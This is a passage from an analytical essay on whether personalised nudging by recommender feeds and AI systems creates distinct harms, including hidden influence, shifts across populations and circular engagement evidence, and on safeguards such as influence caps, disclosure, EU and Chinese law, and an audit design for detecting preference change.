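The comparison with parents suggests a partial answer. Someone who decides to adopt may not yet have a parent's preferences, but can knowingly accept an experience that is likely to create them. They agree to the process without having to endorse the result in advance. Nina could have done the same by choosing to watch reality shows for a year to see whether she came to like them. But she never made that choice, and by the time anyone asked for her opinion, the app had already helped to shape it.

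## Is personalised nudging at scale a distinct problem?

The app that changed Nina's taste would have millions of other viewers, each with a different feed. Critics argue that personalising influence at this scale creates problems that a cafeteria or a billboard does not. Defenders reply that shops and advertisers have always shaped what people buy, and that software only does it more efficiently. The critics have at least five arguments, only some of which depend on people's preferences changing.

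### Influence that nobody else sees

People in a cafeteria can all see where the fruit is and complain about it together. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that personalisation removes this possibility. If one person gets a warning about sugar and a neighbour does not, they have no shared experience to discuss. In the extreme case, they share only a general notice that their software may contain nudges, which Koralus thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

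Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that the secrecy itself is the problem. They define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decisions, and they worry about it more when it targets an individual's weaknesses. Their clearest case is a leaked Facebook document from 2017 that, according to an Australian newspaper, described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt anxious or useless. Facebook denied that the tools it described were for targeting advertisements.

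Susser and colleagues judge Uber's notifications less harshly. The app tells drivers who try to log off that they are, for example, $10 away from earning $330. Drivers can see this pressure, so it is not manipulation by their definition. It would be manipulation if Uber secretly matched the goal to bills the driver had to pay.

Companies can answer that users agreed to all this in the terms of service. But Yeung cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they accept. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, describe a test in which six people accepted Wi-Fi terms that required them to hand over their first-born child. Yeung adds that consent to sharing data is not consent to deception. A social network that favoured certain candidates in its feeds would need users to agree to that specifically.

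A better reply is that secrecy is neither new nor essential to manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees exactly what is happening. Shop assistants have also always adapted their pitch to each customer, without leaving the kind of record that a feed does. The researchers who studied X were able to compare what different people saw, which suggests that the problem is fixable, but ordinary users still cannot make that comparison themselves.

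### Systems that adapt to refusal

When someone declines a hypernudge, the system changes the prompt and tries again. If each prompt independently has a 5 percent chance of persuading a person, 20 prompts would persuade about 64 percent of people (1 − 0.95²⁰).

This calculation assumes that everyone is equally open to persuasion at every prompt. If 5 percent of people are receptive and the rest are firmly opposed, the 19 prompts after the first achieve nothing. Real groups presumably fall between these extremes.

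A system that adapts when someone refuses its suggestion can also help that person. If a driver ignores a turn, Google Maps finds a new route to the destination the driver chose. The danger comes from systems that respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get the person to comply. Whether a system does this depends on what its operator wants it to achieve.

### Whose interests does the system serve?

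The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues quote, thinks that online influence should cause concern when it comes with "divergent interests". Uber, for example, wants many drivers on the road so that passengers get quick, cheap rides, while drivers earn more per ride when few others are working.

Rubel and colleagues distinguish practical agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out, from cognitive agency, the ability to evaluate one's own beliefs and values. They see little threat to drivers in Uber's default of lining up the next passenger before the current ride ends. A driver with an income target may want this and can see it happening.

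Rubel and colleagues argue that Uber's "boost" scheme leads people to overwork against their own basic values. The scheme paid higher rates to drivers who had completed enough rides the week before. One driver did 94 rides in about three days and described always chasing the top tier.

However, the default they consider harmless is a nudge, while the boost scheme is not, because it changes what drivers earn. They also note that Duolingo pressures users with messages about its weeping mascot, and few people mind because users want to learn a language. Both comparisons suggest that the operator's aims matter more than whether the technique is a nudge.

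The reply is that sellers and buyers have always had partly conflicting interests, and that competition limits the conflict. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, acknowledge that most of these systems try to benefit the user as well as make money, and that people could not navigate the internet without some way of filtering it. The legal scholar Eric Goldman has argued that if a search engine serves people badly, better ones will emerge.

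Yeung argues that a few companies dominate the market and that users can hardly ever detect missing information. The second point is stronger because competition works better against harms that people notice, such as a driver's exhaustion. A diner can taste a bad meal and go elsewhere, but someone using a search engine cannot see a result it left out.

### A small push on a million people

Suppose a million people each choose independently between two options, with even odds. On average, 500,000 choose the first. The standard deviation of that total is √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500, so the total will usually be within 1,000 of the average.

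Suppose one system raises the probability of choosing the first option from 50 to 50.5 percent for each of a million people. The expected number who choose it rises by 5,000, which is ten standard deviations. Yet only about one person in 200 chooses differently, and nobody can tell who they are.

A push of this size could decide a close election. Yeung discusses what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "digital gerrymandering", in which a platform uses its data to influence how people vote. Benn and Lazar think such cases call for a structural objection, one about how power, knowledge and resources are distributed across society. An effect too small to give any individual a serious complaint can still be large enough that the public should decide who may cause it.

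The effects of rival systems could cancel out. If 1,000 systems had 1,000 users each, and each system pushed its users half a percentage point in a random direction, each would change its own users' total by five people. The combined change would have a standard deviation of 5 × √1,000, or about 158 people, which is less than the variation from chance alone.

But this works only if the systems choose their directions independently. If 60 percent of them push towards the first option and 40 percent towards the second, the net shift is 1,000 people. Koralus warns that models trained on the same data may behave very similarly. Competitors that all maximise viewing time may also favour the same kinds of video.

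Real choices are not independent either, so a news story could easily sway more than 5,000 people. Newspapers and broadcasters have long been able to push a whole audience in the same direction, but everyone can read the same newspaper. A personalised system can push people towards the same outcome with a different message for each of them, which makes the common direction hard to spot.

### What people stop learning

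Koralus is also concerned with how societies correct their mistakes. In markets and in science, many people make their own decisions, see what happens and adjust. No central planner sets most prices or decides what scientists believe. Koralus calls this decentralised adaptive learning and values it more than any particular result, because circumstances keep changing.

A nudge depends on its designer's view of how the world works and what is good for people. If people make most of their decisions through AI systems with such a view built in, they have fewer chances to discover that it is wrong. Koralus gives the example of pensions. Final-salary schemes once required almost no decisions from employees, which probably left them less prepared when reforms made them plan for themselves. A default fund helps them now but may leave them unprepared again if conditions change.

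A strong default could slow learning by reducing the number of people who try the alternatives. Suppose a neglected pension plan improves and now satisfies 54 percent of the people who try it, up from 50. If 2,000 people try the plan, the standard error of the measured share is about 1.1 percentage points, and the improvement is easy to detect. If the default leaves only 100 people trying it, the standard error is 5 points, which is too large to distinguish the improvement from chance.

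A central system could avoid this by offering the neglected plan to more people and telling everyone the result, which might be faster than waiting for individuals to find out. Koralus replies that such systems are not guaranteed to adapt as well as many independent people, and that letting them revise their own aims would threaten democratic control. The warning is plausible, but Koralus has no measurements of lost learning. If AI nudges are as weak as some analyses of ordinary nudges suggest, people will keep trying other options and the danger will be small.

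Koralus's alternative is AI that helps people inquire. Its goal would be "erotetic equilibrium", in which a person's judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions. For example, someone ordering dinner in a hurry might choose fish and vegetables, and would still choose them after thinking about health and delivery time. A banner showing the most popular dish could make them worry about missing out and order something they would not choose on reflection. A better assistant would raise the questions that matter to them and leave the answer open, as a good philosophy tutor does. Users would control their own assistants and could choose between competing ones.

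This would give people more chances to disagree with the system, but the choice of questions can itself steer them, as when an assistant asks a meat-eater only about animal suffering. Koralus accepts that a tutor's views influence which questions come up, and therefore requires the assistant itself to seek the truth. That is difficult for a user to check. Koralus also cites the AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories as an early sign that the goal is realistic, but those conversations were meant to lead people to a particular conclusion.

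### Giving people what they want

If a feed influences what people engage with, their engagement is weak evidence that the feed suits them. Yet companies often defend their systems by citing how people use them. Facebook, for example, altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between them, and defended the experiment as part of making content "as relevant and engaging as possible".

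Suppose a feed recommends 900 comedies and 100 documentaries, and viewers watch 30 percent of each, or 270 comedies and 30 documentaries. Comedies look nine times as popular, although viewers are equally likely to watch either kind when they see it. The company can correct this by dividing each genre's views by the number of times it was recommended.

Now suppose that after a year, viewers watch 40 percent of the comedies and 20 percent of the documentaries they see. The corrected figures show a preference for comedies. If the feed created that preference, the figures reflect only its effect on viewers. A survey would have the same problem, because viewers would sincerely say they preferred comedies. To find out whether the feed created the preference, the company would need earlier measurements and a comparison group that had used a different feed.

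Yeung compares users of digital services to gamblers, drawing on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of casinos. The gambling industry uses data on players to redesign its machines and cites their continued play as evidence that it is giving them what they want, even though they keep playing partly because of the design. Koralus fears something similar with AI advisers, which could influence the standards people use to judge advice and to decide whether to keep taking it.

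Every business has this problem to some degree. A bookshop that fills its window with thrillers will sell more thrillers and may then order more of them. Its sales are still useful evidence of what customers want, because customers can ignore the window. Milli and colleagues' results from Twitter suggest that users of feeds also keep some independent judgement. The comparison with gambling addiction therefore goes too far for most users, but the circularity is a good reason not to treat engagement as proof of satisfaction.

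### The case that little is new

Worries about hidden persuasion are much older than personalised feeds. In 1957, the journalist Vance Packard accused advertisers of using psychology to exploit people's hidden weaknesses. Susser and colleagues think online manipulation differs because it can target weaknesses specific to each person, while television advertisements and billboards mostly have to rely on ones that nearly everyone shares.

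That difference matters less if targeting does not work well. White (2024) argues in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* that critics exaggerate how much control these systems have over people. White draws on the writer Tim Hwang, who cites a 2009 study in which about 8 percent of users made 85 percent of the clicks on advertisements. Many of those clicks came from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway. In a 2013 study of more than a million customers, online advertisements had little or no effect on people between 20 and 40.

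These studies are old, and advertisements are easier to ignore than a feed someone chose to open. But newer results also suggest modest effects, including the small gain from giving political chatbots personal profiles and the small shift in attitudes on X. White concludes only that control is a poor explanation of the harm from automated influence, not that such influence is harmless.

The small effects of nudges are good evidence against the claim that software controls individuals, but weaker evidence against the concern that it pushes many people in the same direction, because even a shift of half a percentage point can matter across a large population.

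Personalisation can also protect people from a bad nudge, as with John and Susan's pension contributions. This matters most for low-wage workers, who may need the money now but keep a high default contribution rate because they never look at the form. Koralus cites research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and a stronger effect on others, who disliked the labels. Sunstein therefore suggests using AI to tailor such interventions.

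People buy alarm clocks and apps that block distracting websites, so Koralus is too quick to doubt that anyone would buy an assistant that showed them warnings they hated, and to conclude that such an assistant would make sense only under central control. But the benefit of personalised nudging depends on personalising the goal as well as the method. Personalising only the method could make low-paid workers even more likely to save money they need for rent.

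### Which concerns need preference change?

Each element of personalised nudging has precedents, but the combination creates a distinct problem. One operator can pursue a single aim across a very large population while showing people different things, so neither they nor their neighbours can easily see the pattern. This is a problem even if nobody's preferences change. Preference change is necessary only for the hardest form of circular evidence, in which people sincerely endorse a system because it has changed their tastes.

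| Concern | If only behaviour changes | What preference change would add |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Holds, even for people who would have made the same choice anyway | People may not object when they find out |
| Adapting to refusal | Holds if refusing repeatedly takes effort | People may stop refusing |
| Conflicting interests | Holds, since people can lose money, time or sleep | The loss may no longer feel like one |
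| A common push | Holds, since votes and purchases count whatever people prefer | The effect could outlast the system |
| Less collective learning | Holds if fewer people try alternatives | People may lose interest in alternatives |
| Circular evidence | Holds for raw engagement, but correcting for exposure helps | Corrected figures and surveys may mislead too |

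## What can limit unwanted preference change?

Once a feed has changed what someone likes, both their clicks and their sincere answers will favour the feed. Safeguards therefore work best before the change happens, or when they compare people's current preferences with a record of what they wanted earlier. They also need to allow welcome changes, since people use software to acquire tastes as well as satisfy them.

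### Asking people how they want to change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system cannot tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without knowing users' meta-preferences. They criticise the safe-shift penalty because it can penalise shifts that users welcome.

A system could ask users which preferences they wish they had, which they want to change, and which means of influence they accept. Someone may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure and wish they didn't, but still not want to lose that enjoyment. Other people want a taste they lack, such as someone who dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to enjoy them.

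Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it. Showing inferences is easier to carry out, but it mainly corrects the system's mistakes, because someone who came to love musicals through the feed would confirm the inference.

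Asking people to consent to preference changes requires accurate forecasts of those changes. Suppose 1 in 100 recommended series would noticeably change a viewer's tastes, and the system flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 series, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 15 percent of its warnings would be right, and viewers would probably learn to dismiss them.

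A system could also change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this risk but leave open how easy it would be. A dated record of people's meta-preferences would help. If Nina had told her streaming app at the start that she wanted to stay interested in documentaries, the app could remind her of this every few months and ask whether she still agreed. She could still change her mind, but she would notice the drift earlier.

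### Capping the size and speed of change

Another approach is to limit how much a system may change people, whatever the direction. *Constructive Alignment* proposes this under the name "bounded influence". Let *θ*<sub>t</sub> be a person's preferences at time *t*, *π* the system's policy and *π*<sub>0</sub> a baseline policy for comparison. The divergence at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[*θ*<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[*θ*<sub>t</sub>]).

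E is the average expected under a policy, and *d* is a measure of distance. For a single rating, *d* can be the difference. The system has to keep the sum of the divergences within a total budget, and each one below a separate maximum.

Suppose a viewer's liking for reality shows would stay at 3 out of 10 under the baseline, but one feed raises it gradually and another raises it all at once.

| Month | Liking with gradual feed | Divergence | Liking with abrupt feed | Divergence |
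|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | | 6 |

The paper's monthly maximum is meant to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the total divergence from the baseline. With a maximum of 2.5, the abrupt feed passes and the gradual one fails in the third month. A speed limit would cap how much the divergence grows each month. With a cap of 1.5 points a month, the gradual feed would pass and the abrupt one would fail.

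Averages can also hide changes in preferences. If a feed moves half its users from 5 to 2 on a preference scale and the other half from 5 to 8, the average stays at 5. A company that compared only averages would find no difference, even though every user's preferences had changed. It would need to compare individuals or the whole distribution of preferences.

As with the safe-shift penalty, the result depends heavily on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. If a maths app raises a pupil's interest from 3 to 7 and a good tutor would have done the same, the divergence is 4 points from the minimal-intervention baseline and zero from the tutor baseline.

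Companies would need to compare every new version of a feed with the same baseline. If they compared each version with the previous one instead, five updates could each shift users by 1 point, staying under a cap of 1.5, and together shift them by 5 points.

A company would have to estimate *θ* from choices, feedback or what people write, all of which can also change because of habit or new beliefs. The paper therefore treats beliefs separately and adds a rule that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. This rule would cover a chatbot that persuades people with false claims. The paper sketches the proposal mathematically but reports no experiment and doesn't specify how large the caps should be. Even if preference change were measured well, a cap would block some welcome changes and allow small unwelcome ones, so it would work better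 alongside meta-preferences than instead of them.

### Telling people about the nudge

Disclosure is much simpler, but it seems to give people little protection. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.23).

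That small advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias gave estimates slightly below zero, while a third gave 0.40. In the studies that also had a group without a nudge, disclosure made no significant difference. The Utrecht review's conclusion that disclosing a nudge does not usually weaken it is still the safest. That conclusion applies mainly to defaults, which account for 88 percent of the results, and only two of the publications report field experiments.

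This suggests that a government can be open about its nudges without making them much less effective, so openness is unlikely to help people resist them.

In some cases, disclosing a nudge does weaken its effect. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, describes an experiment on charitable giving in which disclosing a default reduced the share of people who donated part of a bonus from 62 to 50 percent. Many disclosures may also fail because people do not take them in. In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about the nudge. In another pair of experiments, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60 percent did with one.

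If noticing a default made people immune to it, the disclosure in those experiments would have reduced the share of susceptible people from about 67 to 40 percent, shrinking a 10-point effect to 6 points. A small study could easily miss that difference. The wording of a disclosure can also influence choices. Michaelsen cites a study in which the disclosure message influenced choices at least as much as the default did, so adding it created a "double nudge".

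These experiments measured choices, intentions and opinions of the nudge, but did not test whether a disclosure would keep someone's tastes from changing over a year. Another reason to doubt that it would is that the investors who noticed an AI model's tailored arguments still changed their rankings.

### Reflection and self-nudging

*The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies* (John, 2023) describes "nudge plus", which adds a prompt to reflect just before, during or soon after an ordinary nudge. A canteen might make fruit the default and also ask students what they want to eat that week and why. The idea grew out of research on citizens' juries and similar forums, which encourage people to think but are hard to run on a large scale.

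Prompting people to consider alternatives could help most while a preference is still unsettled, and less once it has changed. Asking people to list the advantages of the other option can eliminate a default's effect. A similar prompt might ask someone like Nina to compare documentaries with reality shows before she drifts towards either.

John also warns that reflection can give people only an illusion of autonomy. A doctor may let a patient choose among three treatments, yet describe them in a way that steers the patient toward one. The patient may be less alert to this influence than to an obvious nudge. John still thinks some reflection is usually better than none.

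In self-nudging, people rearrange their own surroundings. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, suggest putting chocolate spread in the fridge, where it hardens and takes longer to use. Online, people can turn off notifications, switch the screen to greyscale, or replace a social media home page with a news site. Under their proposal, governments would teach people how nudges work and let them choose their own goals.

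Self-nudging mostly changes behaviour, but it could also protect preferences by reducing what people are exposed to. Reijula and Hertwig say that nobody has tested their examples as interventions. They also note that people have to recognise a problem before they look for a solution. Someone who wishes they watched less can turn off autoplay, but someone who has come to love what it plays has no reason to. People can also overdo self-control, as misers do.

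### What European law covers

Laws can work even when users don't notice the problem, but the EU's rules mostly concern decisions and interfaces. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative systems, and the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. In November 2026, the European Commission published a proposal for a consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act*.

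| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Applies since February 2025 | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impairs informed decisions, leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
| DSA, Article 25 | Applies | A platform interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
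| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | Apply | A platform that does not explain the main factors in its recommendations, or a very large one that offers no option without profiling |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposal | An online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour |

The AI Act's ban could reach gradual influence, since its preamble mentions harms that build up over time. But a slow change of taste would be hard to prosecute. Nina could make an informed choice every evening, and a court would have to work out what she would have chosen without the app's influence. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 say that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met, and that it does not cover lawful persuasion. In 2022, when the Act was still a draft, Franklin and colleagues argued that it should take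 account of preference change and count lost time and autonomy as harms. The final ban refers to behaviour and decisions, not preferences.

The DSA's option without profiling lets users reduce a feed's influence, but the experiment with X's two feeds suggests that it may not undo the influence the feed has already had. The DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces deals more directly with beliefs. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent harm from manipulative and addictive design.

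The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover more companies than Article 25 of the DSA. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that existing consumer and data protection laws cover. Article 10 of the proposal would apply to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for certain cross-border infringements. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

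According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A design that keeps people watching could therefore break the law even if they buy nothing. This test still concerns behaviour rather than preferences. If a feed has changed someone's tastes, watching more may be what they now want, so a regulator would have to focus on how the design affected their earlier decisions.

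Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another to protect children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*).

Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it leaves too much responsibility with users. The evidence on defaults supports this concern, because many people will leave the features on unless they are off from the start.

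ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a definition of addictive features based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television. ITIF is right that hours of use alone cannot distinguish a compulsion from a hobby. The same problem affects the Commission's estimate, cited by Domínguez de Olazábal, that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. The estimate includes the value of lost time, and whether time was lost depends partly on which of the user's preferences count.

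Since March 2022, China has forbidden recommendation algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and has required services to let users delete the tags used to target them. Deleting tags gives people some control over future recommendations. But to enforce the ban on addictive algorithms, a regulator would need a way to tell addiction from enthusiasm.

### An audit for preference change

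None of the rules in the table requires a company to find out whether its feed has changed people's preferences. An audit could check this by combining methods that researchers have mostly used separately.

A study of preference change should start with new users, because long-standing users' preferences may already have changed. Before seeing a feed, participants would rate several kinds of clips and say which tastes they would like to gain, keep or avoid. Researchers would then randomly assign them to either a personalised feed or one that ignores their profile, for perhaps six months.

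Everyone would then get the same fixed feed for two months, without the accounts they had followed during the experiment. They would also get the same facts on any subject where the feeds might have changed their beliefs.

Researchers would measure considered preferences only after that. Participants would watch whole clips without seeing likes or predicted ratings, rate them, and take a few days to choose a subscription they would actually receive. Researchers could also check whether the difference extended to other choices, such as which books people borrow.

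To tell whether a change was unwanted, researchers would ask people at the start which tastes they did not want to develop. Among those who did not want to develop a taste for reality shows, they would later compare people who got the personalised feed with people who did not. The comparison would be fair because everyone answered before seeing a feed. If the people who got the personalised feed now liked reality shows more than the others did, the feed had probably caused a change they had not wanted. Researchers should also ask people how they now view the change, since people can change their minds for good reasons.

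The audit would need about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of turning on X's algorithm (0.12 standard deviations). If only half the effect survived the two months, it would need about 4,360 per group. Researchers would also have to keep surveying people who left the app, because those who stayed might be the ones who liked the feed. A null result after six months would not rule out changes over several years.

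Companies have records of what each user saw and did, and they can assign feeds at random, but their records do not contain users' considered preferences. Outside researchers can measure those preferences with surveys, but they rarely control the feed. The experiment on X was possible only because the site already offered two feeds.

The DSA lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. X's fine was partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Approved researchers could ask for the results of experiments a company has already run, but access to data does not let them assign feeds to users. A full audit would therefore need either a company's cooperation or a regulator with the power to order one.
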